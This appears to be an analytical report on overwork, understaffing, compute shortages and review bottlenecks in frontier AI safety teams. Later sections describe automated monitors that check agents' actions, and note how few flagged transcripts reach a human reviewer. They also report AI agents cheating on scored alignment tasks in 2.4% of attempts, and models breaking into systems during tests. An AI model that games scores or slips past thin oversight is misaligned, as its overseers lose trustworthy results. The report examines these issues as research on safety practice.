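If a behaviour occurs in one in 1,000 runs, a rested reader who always recognises it has a 63% chance of finding it in 1,000 transcripts. A second reader who works 50% longer and gets through 1,500 transcripts, but is tired enough to miss the behaviour four times out of ten, has a 59% chance. In this example, longer hours help only if the tired reader still catches the behaviour more than two-thirds of the time. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often safety staff recognise such behaviour at the end of a sprint.

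Fatigue is harder to manage in safety testing than in jobs where poor work soon becomes obvious. If a reviewer misses a warning sign in a transcript, the result looks the same as a clean one, and the team may not learn of the mistake until customers are using the model.

Davide Fucci, Giuseppe Scanniello and colleagues, in *Need for Sleep* (2018), directly tested how sleep loss affects programming, which takes up much of a tester's day. They gave a programming task to 45 students, about half of whom had stayed awake the whole night before. The sleepless students' code was about 50% worse at doing what the task required. The students were beginners, and a whole night without sleep is more extreme than most sprints, so an experienced engineer who slept five hours would probably do better. But safety staff write and repair test software in the last days before a launch, and a bug in it can make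 a dangerous model look safe.

### Working against a deadline

Tight deadlines can make people work faster without tiring them, and in the right conditions this does little harm. Mika Mäntylä, Kai Petersen and colleagues tested this on 54 students in *Time Pressure* (2014). The students reviewed written software requirements and developed tests for the software, sometimes with plenty of time and sometimes with little. They got much more done per hour under time pressure. The researchers found no statistically significant drop in the quality of the results and no sign that the students became more frustrated.

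OpenAI could fairly cite this to defend its shorter testing windows, because one of the tasks was writing tests. But Mäntylä and his colleagues recommended only moderate pressure, for limited periods and on straightforward, well-structured work. Running a familiar set of hacking challenges on a new model fits that description, but Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 didn't because it required new experiments. The students also faced no consequences for missing a flaw, and their time pressure ended with the session.

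Deadlines do more harm when people can save time by cutting corners that nobody will see. Robert Austin reached this conclusion with a mathematical model in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). In his model, developers care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. A manager notices late work at once but may never notice careless work, so a developer who is behind has a reason to take a shortcut.

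Austin also concluded that very aggressive deadlines can remove the temptation to take shortcuts, because when nearly everyone misses them, being late no longer looks bad. This only works if staff are able to finish late. A company that has announced a launch date will not usually let testers run past it, so they have to leave out some of the work or do it less thoroughly.

Anthropic describes the same temptation when it warns that rushed teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand. The software would run, the team would meet its deadline, and a reviewer might be unable to tell how carefully anyone had read the changes.

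### Longer days with AI tools

AI tools can write code and summarise transcripts in minutes, but researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that they can also add to people's work. The researchers followed an unnamed American technology company with 200 employees for eight months and held 40 in-depth interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. Fortune (2026) reports that employees with AI tools completed more work and took on a greater variety of tasks.

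The extra work spread beyond the old working hours into what had been breaks, often without a manager asking for it, according to Digital Trends' *Tech giants are gaga over AI, but employees say the AI race*. An hours cap aimed at demanding managers might miss this overwork, because employees may not count a quick request to an AI tool at lunch as work.

The research is still in progress and covers only one company, which was not a frontier AI developer. Interviews can show how people's habits changed, but without a similar company that lacked the tools, it is hard to know how much of the change was due to AI. A busy year or a new boss can also lengthen the working day.

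Events at the developers are at least consistent with the Berkeley findings. Digital Trends cites Anthropic's figure that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this overstates the productivity gain. Even so, employees told the BBC that their employers simply expected more of them. TechSpot reported that Meta's chief technology officer called a request for extra days off "very dumb" and wants employees to use the time they save to do more work. OpenAI has publicly encouraged other companies to try four-day weeks, but the former employee who spoke to the BBC said OpenAI had not tried one itself while they were there.

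Safety staff also have more work when engineers use AI to build more tools and run more experiments, because there is more for people to check. If a team uses an AI model to run ten times as many tests and still wants a person to read the oddest 1% of transcripts, that person has ten times as many to read. Automation saves time overall only if the team also becomes more selective about what people review.

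### Choice and urgency

Many researchers defend their long hours. People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said that the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, but they repeatedly added that they worked this way by choice. Sewak said she worked long hours because she had so many ideas to try before time ran out, and "you don't want to let ideas go unexplored." Some of these people are also very well paid, and it is not obvious that adults who give up weekends for fascinating work on those terms are being exploited.

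Others have less choice. Meta employees told the BBC that the company "drafted" people onto AI teams, and one said that those who refused had to quit. The former OpenAI employee described harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. In such a company, employees who see their colleagues working 70-hour weeks can feel pressure to do the same without being ordered to. Even people who choose long hours freely may affect others, because a safety tester who misses something out of tiredness puts the public at risk without its consent.

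Safety staff can give a stronger reason for working long hours than personal choice. If AI is advancing as fast as they think, delaying a safeguard by a year may make it too late to prevent some harm. Newcomers can't always take over the work at short notice. Someone who understands a dangerous new behaviour on the Friday before a launch has a good reason to work that weekend.

The argument that urgency justifies exhausting hours works best for a short emergency followed by rest. OpenAI gave most of its staff a week off in 2025 to recover. But Batson said major advances now arrive "every few months", and when launches are that close together, one sprint can run into the next. Axios distinguishes a burst of work from a regular 996 schedule, which it says often leads to burnout and lower productivity. If Pencavel's results hold even roughly for research, by the tenth exhausting week staff may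 be achieving little more than they would in a 56-hour week, with worse attention.

The argument also depends on who works the extra hours. A safety researcher who stays late finishes a safeguard sooner, but when the people who make models more capable stay late, the next model also arrives sooner and safety staff have less time to prepare for it. If both groups work 90 hours a week, faster model development may partly offset the extra safety work.

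Nathan Lambert wrote in his essay *Burning out* (2025) that burnout had narrowed his judgement. He was then building open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. He is one person and did not do safety testing at a frontier developer, but he describes a harm that most studies of output miss. A researcher with narrowed judgement may keep finishing tasks at a good rate without noticing that they are the wrong tasks. That could do more damage than a slower pace in safety research, where someone has to imagine how a model might misbehave before anyone can test for it.

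DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, may have succeeded without very long hours. Two former employees told Reuters in February 2025 that they usually worked eight-hour days there, although China's technology industry is known for 996, a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. The month before, DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Two accounts don't show how everyone at DeepSeek worked, and the company also had talented staff and a large supply of chips. But its success makes it harder to argue that a company must exhaust its researchers to build a competitive model.

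## How many people work on safety, and what understaffing does

Long hours can make up for a shortage of people, but frontier AI developers do not publish how many people their safety teams have. The best available counts are estimates from public information such as LinkedIn profiles.

### Estimates of safety staff

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to tell Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how many people they have working on safety, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, 2026). The firm searched LinkedIn, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 safety staff across the four companies. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, puts their total staff at more than 11,000. On these figures, safety staff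 would be at most about 3.4% of employees.

The count could be too high or too low. The column describes the 373 as working full time on safety, but Glass.ai also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, whom companies usually pay for each flaw they report. A search of public pages also misses people who keep no profile or don't describe their work. Olson acknowledges that the search probably missed some relevant staff at every company.

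Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic's safety staff "materially understates" the true number, because people in all its key teams work on safety. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind called its team extensive. None of the three gave a figure, and xAI did not reply. The objection that Glass.ai undercounted is plausible, but the companies could have settled the matter by giving their own numbers. Even if Glass.ai found only half the safety staff, the share of employees working on safety would still be below 7%.

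The column doesn't give separate figures for the other three companies. Less reliable secondhand estimates put OpenAI at about 200 people and xAI at two or three. If those estimates are right, about 50 of the 373 worked at Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's share is easier to estimate because the company has since disclosed its headcount in the prospectus for its planned share sale. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that the company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026. If it grew by the same percentage every month, it had about 3,200 employees when Olson's column appeared in March, and its 119 safety staff made up 3.7% of them. It would have needed about 195 safety staff by September to keep that share.

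### What counts as safety work

Glass.ai defined safety broadly, counting people who align models with human values, keep AI tools secure or try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be unable to do another.

The number of safety staff at a company depends heavily on who is counted. In August 2026, after its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Counting all of them as safety staff would raise Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic from 119 to about 270, even though the move would not have added any alignment researchers, such as those who study deception in models.

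Some analysts instead read a company's published research agendas and papers, then estimate how many full-time people the work would need. This leaves out staff who help with safety only occasionally and those whose work is never published, such as people who monitor models inside the company.

The LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* measures output rather than staff, using an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other topics. Titles are weak evidence of what a publication contains. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret while publishing safety research, so safety may make up a much larger share of their publications than of their staff.

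### Teams that closed and people who left

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. OpenAI closed the team, saying it was integrating the group into its wider research.

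Superalignment was only part of OpenAI's safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the risks of very advanced AI and only about 16 remained. Longterm Wiki also gives 14 departures from a staff of about 30. These figures are approximate because Kokotajlo was recalling the size of a loosely defined group, which he had left because he distrusted the company. They also cover a narrower kind of work than Glass.ai counted, and comparing them with the 2026 estimates can't show whether OpenAI's safety staff grew or shrank.

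In February 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other jobs, calling this a routine reorganisation. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had six or seven people. They had mainly helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, so a strict count of safety staff might not have included them.

OpenAI made a larger change in July, when it moved to merge safety and research under a new vice president. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which also described the merger. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reported that one executive would run both. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, left soon afterwards.

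In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* calls the changes staff cuts, although it describes senior staff in separate teams taking over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied closing the team, and Constantin (2026) added the denial to her report, *OpenAI preparedness team*. An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

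In both accounts, separate leaders are responsible for separate dangers. The accounts differ on whether a central team still exists, and neither gives the number of people who do the work now or did it before.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* sets out the case for placing safety staff in other teams. A separate team that arrives at the end of development finds problems after others have made most of the important decisions, while someone who works with the people training the model can object much earlier. But that person may also report to a manager whose main goal is a more capable model, and may find it harder to oppose a launch. Moving safety staff into other teams can therefore weaken their independence, even if the amount of safety work stays the same.

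Anthropic has lost senior people too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted much more attention. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives".

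Coxon, however, was not one of the safety staff. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he had spent three years researching how to train AI models. His departure did not leave fewer people to test Anthropic's models. Two of the company's senior safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with some of what he said but stayed in their jobs, so resignations are a poor measure of how worried the staff are.

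OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had been central to investigating the Hugging Face break-in, its most serious incident. The three made the firings public on 8 October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the break-in, and said OpenAI told him he was fired for his communication with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company as citing a "significant breach of trust" and denying that the researchers' safety concerns played any part. OpenAI has not given enough detail for outsiders to judge who is right.

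These cases show that safety teams have lost experienced leaders, but they can't show that the teams have shrunk, because the news covers a well-known researcher's resignation but usually not the hiring of ten junior engineers. A company growing as fast as Anthropic could add safety staff every month and still have fewer who remember how the last model was tested.

### Why a small shortage can cause long delays

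A team that is only slightly too small can fall far behind. Suppose a safety team reviews requests to test a model, approve a safeguard or look into an incident. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a request to its completion is:

**time to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)**

Capacity is the number of reviews the team could finish in a week if it always had work. Arrivals are the average number of new requests in a week. The table shows what happens to a team with a capacity of 10.

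| New requests per week | Spare capacity per week | Average time to completion | Average number unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 weeks | 99 |

Going from 8 requests a week to 9.5 adds about 19% to the workload but makes the average review take four times as long. The average also rises from half a week to two weeks if requests stay at 8 a week but departures reduce the team's capacity from 10 to 8.5.

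The delay grows so quickly because work arrives unevenly. In a quiet week the team runs out of requests, and it can't save those idle hours for a busy week. A team with plenty of spare capacity soon clears the backlog from a busy week, but one with almost none often hasn't caught up before the next busy week comes.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the whole team works on one review at a time, takes them in order and never drops any. If every review took the same amount of work, the average delays for 8 and 9.5 requests would be 0.3 and 1.05 weeks. If five people worked separately and each could finish two reviews a week, the averages would be about 0.8 and 2.3 weeks. In both cases the delay still roughly triples.

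The least realistic assumption is that the load stays steady, because safety work comes in bursts before launches and after incidents. With a steady 9.5 requests a week, the queue could take years to reach its long-run average, but a burst lengthens it immediately. Spare capacity then matters even more. If ten extra requests arrive at once, a team with spare capacity for two reviews a week needs about five weeks to catch up, while a team with spare capacity for only half a review a week needs about twenty.

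When the launch date is fixed, understaffing may lead to less thorough testing instead of a delay. No frontier AI developer has published how many requests its safety teams receive or how long they take, so the figures here are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that managers should see a fully occupied team as a risk when the next incident happens, not as a sign of efficiency.

Under the formula, dividing a safety team among other teams can also lengthen the time each request takes. If a team that can finish 10 requests a week splits into two halves that each receive 4 and can finish 5, the average time doubles to one week, because one half may be idle while the other is overloaded. Staff can avoid this by helping each other across teams, provided their new managers allow it and they have the right skills. Each review may also be quicker if staff work closer to the model's developers.

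### Why hiring late helps slowly

Companies can't quickly fix a shortage by hiring people once the work is late. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. He called this rule an oversimplification, but both reasons also apply to safety teams.

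Suppose a team of ten people hires five more. For the first six weeks, each newcomer produces nothing useful and takes up ten hours a week of a colleague's time, so the team loses 50 hours a week, or 300 in total. After that, each newcomer contributes a full 40 hours a week. The team then gains 200 hours a week and recovers its loss in another week and a half.

If the launch is four weeks away, hiring reduces the team's working time before it by 200 hours, or an eighth. If the launch is twelve weeks away, hiring adds 900 hours. Hiring the same five people can therefore make an early launch less safe and a later one safer.

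Experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down. They may remember that a certain test fails whenever a server is overloaded, or that a strange phrase in a transcript once led to a serious finding. A newcomer who has read every document may still dismiss the phrase as noise. When an experienced person leaves, some of this knowledge is lost, and their replacement may have nobody to ask. Korbak's successor can take over his contacts at METR, but will have to rebuild the trust between the two organisations.

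Larger teams also need more coordination. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45 and a team of twenty has 190. If every pair meets for half an hour a week, each meeting takes up one hour of staff time, because two people attend. In a 40-hour week, the team of ten would spend 11% of its time in these meetings and the team of twenty would spend 24%. Doubling the staff would therefore add only about 72% to the time left for other work.

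Sensible managers divide a large team so that not everyone has to meet everyone else. If the twenty people form four groups of five, and only the group leaders talk across groups, there are 46 links, almost the same as in the undivided team of ten. But a tester who notices something odd must rely on a leader to pass it on to the right person.

Evidence from real projects mostly supports Brooks. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), by Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer, studied 58 open-source software projects and found that output per developer fell as teams grew, though total output did not necessarily fall. The loss per developer may be smaller among full-time employees, because open-source contributors are often volunteers who come and go.

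Anthropic's transfer of 150 product engineers avoids part of this problem because they already know the company's code and colleagues. Many of them can probably do security and reliability work with little retraining. Learning to design a test for deception would take them much longer. The transfer can therefore relieve a shortage of security engineers quickly, but the engineers can help alignment researchers mainly by taking over their other work.

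Lack of money probably does not keep Anthropic from hiring earlier. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suitable people may be scarce, and existing staff can train only a limited number at once. Both are reasons to hire well before a launch, when training newcomers does not take time away from testing a model.

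### Can a small expert team do better?

A company could reply that the number of people matters less than how good they are. Olson's column has a strong example, although she uses it to make a different point. A core team of about a dozen people, or about 0.3% of a workforce of some 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's work on predicting protein shapes, which won its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a share of a Nobel Prize.

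The protein team had advantages that safety researchers often lack. It could learn from protein structures that biologists had spent decades collecting, and a regular competition measured how accurate each new method was. Tests for deception are harder to score, because a model that passes might be honest or might have recognised the test.

Small teams do seem to be good at producing new ideas. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They found that small teams more often introduced ideas that drew attention away from earlier work, while large teams more often developed existing ones. They inferred this mostly from citation patterns, and it does not follow that halving a large team would make it more inventive. Still, the finding is a good reason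 not to judge alignment research by headcount alone.

Testing and monitoring depend much more on the total hours staff can work. Three people, however brilliant, can't stay on call around the clock for long, because each would have to cover 56 hours a week. No one of them can be an expert in biology, hacking and deception, so a company that wants to look for many different dangers before a launch needs people with different training working at the same time.

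A small team is also more fragile. Five experts who each finish two reviews a week have the same capacity as ten people who each finish one, 10 reviews a week. With 8 new requests a week, both teams can keep up. If one of the ten leaves, capacity drops to 9 and the average review takes a week instead of half a week. If one of the five experts leaves, capacity drops to 8, which leaves no spare capacity, and the backlog grows until the team does.

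## How computing power sets the schedule of safety research

A safety team with enough people still has to wait if it can't get enough computing power. Developers train and test large models on specialised processors, which they buy or rent by the tens of thousands. These cost so much that companies try to keep them running day and night, and staff often have to fit their work around them.

### The cost of idle processors

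The daily cost of a group of processors is easy to work out:

**daily cost = processors × price per hour × 24**

At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, 100,000 processors cost $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day. Prices vary by chip and contract, and at $3 an hour the same processors would cost $7.2 million a day. A company that owns its processors, or has rented them for years ahead, pays most of this whether it uses them or not. Idle time therefore adds little to the bill, but it wastes money the company has already committed and delays its next model.

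If a training run on all 100,000 processors crashes at 11 p.m. and nobody restarts it until 8 a.m., the company wastes $1.8 million. If it pays an engineer $1,000 a night to be on call, it recovers the money once the engineer shortens a stoppage by 18 seconds. Managers therefore have an obvious reason to want somebody watching a large run at night and at weekends.

AI tools can shorten some stoppages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer had to be available to give Claude access to the affected computers, but Claude then traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days of work.

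Researchers who run much smaller experiments face the same pressure. If a researcher starts a ten-hour experiment at 9 a.m., it ends at 7 p.m. If they don't read the result until 9 the next morning, the processors sit idle for 14 hours. By logging on at 7 p.m. to read the result and start another experiment, they could run twice as many in a week. This gives researchers a reason to work in the evening even if nobody tells them to. Software can start the next experiment automatically, but only if that experiment's design doesn't depend on the last result.

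### When other teams need the processors

Moving computers from one team to another can also lengthen working hours. Amin Shali, the former Google engineer who told the BBC about working through the night, blamed such a move. He said Google had shifted processors and memory storage to AI projects, and internal systems that other teams relied on then failed more often. TechSpot and *AI skulle ge mer fritid* (Andersen, 2026) relay his account, including his remark that his sleep and health improved after he left. This is one person's account, and the systems may have failed for other reasons too.

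Allocations of computing power can change quickly when a company falls behind its rivals. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Google DeepMind engineer, who said that Google usually responds to poor results with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities" ("compute" means computing power). At the time, Google had repeatedly missed its release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. The engineer did not mention safety teams, but a safety team that shares processors with model developers could lose some of them in such a reorganisation.

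Much safety research, like other AI research, needs processors because researchers have to train a model to find out whether a method works. Suppose one round of an experiment takes 200,000 processor-hours, and the team needs five rounds, each designed from the results of the last. With 1,000 processors, the five rounds take about six weeks. With 250, they take about five and a half months, long enough for the company to release several new models. All five rounds together use only as much computing as 100,000 processors do in ten hours.

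Working longer hours would barely help this team, because most of the delay is time spent waiting. They are more likely to shrink the experiment, for example by using a smaller model. That saves time, but a smaller model may not be capable of the behaviour they want to study.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This was supposed to protect the team from shortages. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune the following May, reported that the team had never received anything close to that share, citing about six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work.

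According to these sources, the Superalignment team got its processors through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

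Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, supported part of this account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, had voted for the removal and never returned to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share of compute. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start.

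The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the lack of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Outsiders can easily overlook this kind of harm because they never hear about the experiments a team couldn't run.

The promise was also vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the last year. The table applies these readings to a hypothetical case in which the company's computing power doubles every year.

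| Share of the 2023 amount given to the team | Share of company total, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Even on the most generous reading, the team's share of the total falls to 2.5%, because OpenAI had promised a share of only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. On the last reading, which allows for a large final instalment, OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year without technically breaking its promise. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so the team could never have received that instalment.

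Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike with a plan that relied heavily on rigorous testing. Kahn points out that the plan emphasized testing models under development much more than theories for controlling future ones. OpenAI could argue that processors used for such tests also serve safety, but it would have needed to publish how much computing power the tests used for anyone to compare it with the promise.

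### How much Anthropic allocates to safety

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of how much of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 6% during a sample week in July, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, and about 12% counting only research and development driven by AI systems.

These are Anthropic's own figures and cover a single week. They leave out any processors Anthropic uses to serve customers, so safety's share of all its computing power is probably lower. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work after that week, in August, and the share may have changed since.

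It is also unclear what the safety work was. *AI's role in building AI surging* (Raj and Mint) uses the phrase "safety work", while *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) describes the 6% to 12% as going to "safety monitoring". Monitoring uses a lot of computing power when AI models check the work of other models. A company has to monitor its agents to use them safely, but researchers don't learn from this how to train a more honest model.

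Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of a company's attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of staff time while needing fewer processors than training a frontier model. Reading transcripts is one example. But a team that can't get processors will also choose research that doesn't need them, so a low share of computing power may mean either that safety teams need few processors or that they wait a long time for them. Developers could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how long safety teams wait for processors and how many of their requests managers refuse.

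### Agents that work around the clock

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with little human help, and they can run around the clock. In August 2026 about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That amounts to about 5 million agent-hours a week. Matching those hours would take 126,000 people working 40 hours a week, although an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's.

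Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI completes most of the task. It is the second highest level on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic found no area of this work in which Claude was fully autonomous. It based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't check.

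Agents can take over some of the night work. An agent can read the result of a ten-hour experiment at 7 p.m. and start the next one while the researcher has dinner. But if it misunderstood its instructions at 6 p.m., it may spend the whole night on the wrong problem. This gives the researcher a new reason to log on at 10 p.m., which even a cap on working hours might not prevent. Agents also need processors, both to run and for the experiments they start, so a company that adds thousands of agents may have fewer processors left for everyone else.

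People can't watch this many agents directly. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before an agent carries it out. The monitor blocked at least 21,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions Anthropic analysed from August, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these go to a person.

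One employee could read 50 transcripts a week at a little under an hour each. Spending five minutes on each of the 100,000 would take more than 200 people working full time. The arrangement therefore depends on how well the automated systems choose the 50, and the published totals don't show how many serious cases the systems leave out.

### Human review as the bottleneck

Anthropic expects human review to limit AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the size of the limit. Let *r* be the share of a project's time that goes to human review, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes everything else:

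**overall speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r) / s)**

If review takes 20% of the time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the project goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if the rest took no time, the project would go only five times faster. A manager who wants a larger speedup has to speed up the review or skip some of it.

The best measurements come from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a company's code, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

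The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This controls for events that affected the whole company, such as holidays. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but by the researchers' more cautious estimate, AI caused an increase of only about 46%. Longer hours explained little of the gain, although work outside normal hours grew from 7% to 11% of activity.

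Human review did not keep up as the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If 100 pull requests had become 310, the number without human review would have risen from 11 to about 99. Automated reviews made up for much of the decline, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

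Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half. But pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

The company's software did not obviously get worse as a result. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss many defects. The company encouraged AI use and put no limit on what its engineers spent on it, so its experience may not be typical.

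It was also not a frontier AI developer. Customers soon complain when a product breaks, but a faulty safety test can go unnoticed, so a reviewer who approves the test without reading it closely may remove the last check on it.

### What automated researchers can do

Agents may still let a small safety team do far more than its members could alone. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, much like Superalignment's 2023 experiments. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

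At the assumed price, the 100,000 processors cost that much every five and a half minutes. People still chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. The agents tried to correct ten known failures in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in the results because Kirchner works there, Chen was on its fellowship programme and the agents ran on its model Claude.

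For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote down a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and submitted it for scoring. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

**share of gap closed = (new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)**

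Going from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean. This makes the overall score zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by training the model for one test alone.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The five agents cost about $4 an hour each, or about $960 for 48 hours of work. An experienced researcher would earn $1,200 in an eight-hour day at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

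The agents did better than people, but the comparison favoured the agents. Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Many attempts with feedback therefore beat one careful attempt without it, but this does not show that the agents had better ideas.

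People still had to define the task, and in this study they contributed more that way than by suggesting how to solve it. They chose which failures to address, selected and validated the tests, and decided how much general ability a model could lose before they rejected a method. They also banned the agents from copying a stronger model's answers or using test data, and kept the hidden test inaccessible to them. Giving some agents a human idea to start from did not improve the results.

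The agents produced 1,601 methods, and one person would need 40 weeks to check them all at an hour each. Claude therefore checked each method's code before it ran, and the agents had to describe their methods in short papers that a person could read. Afterwards, another automated check flagged suspected cheating, which Claude confirmed in 39 attempts, or 2.4%.

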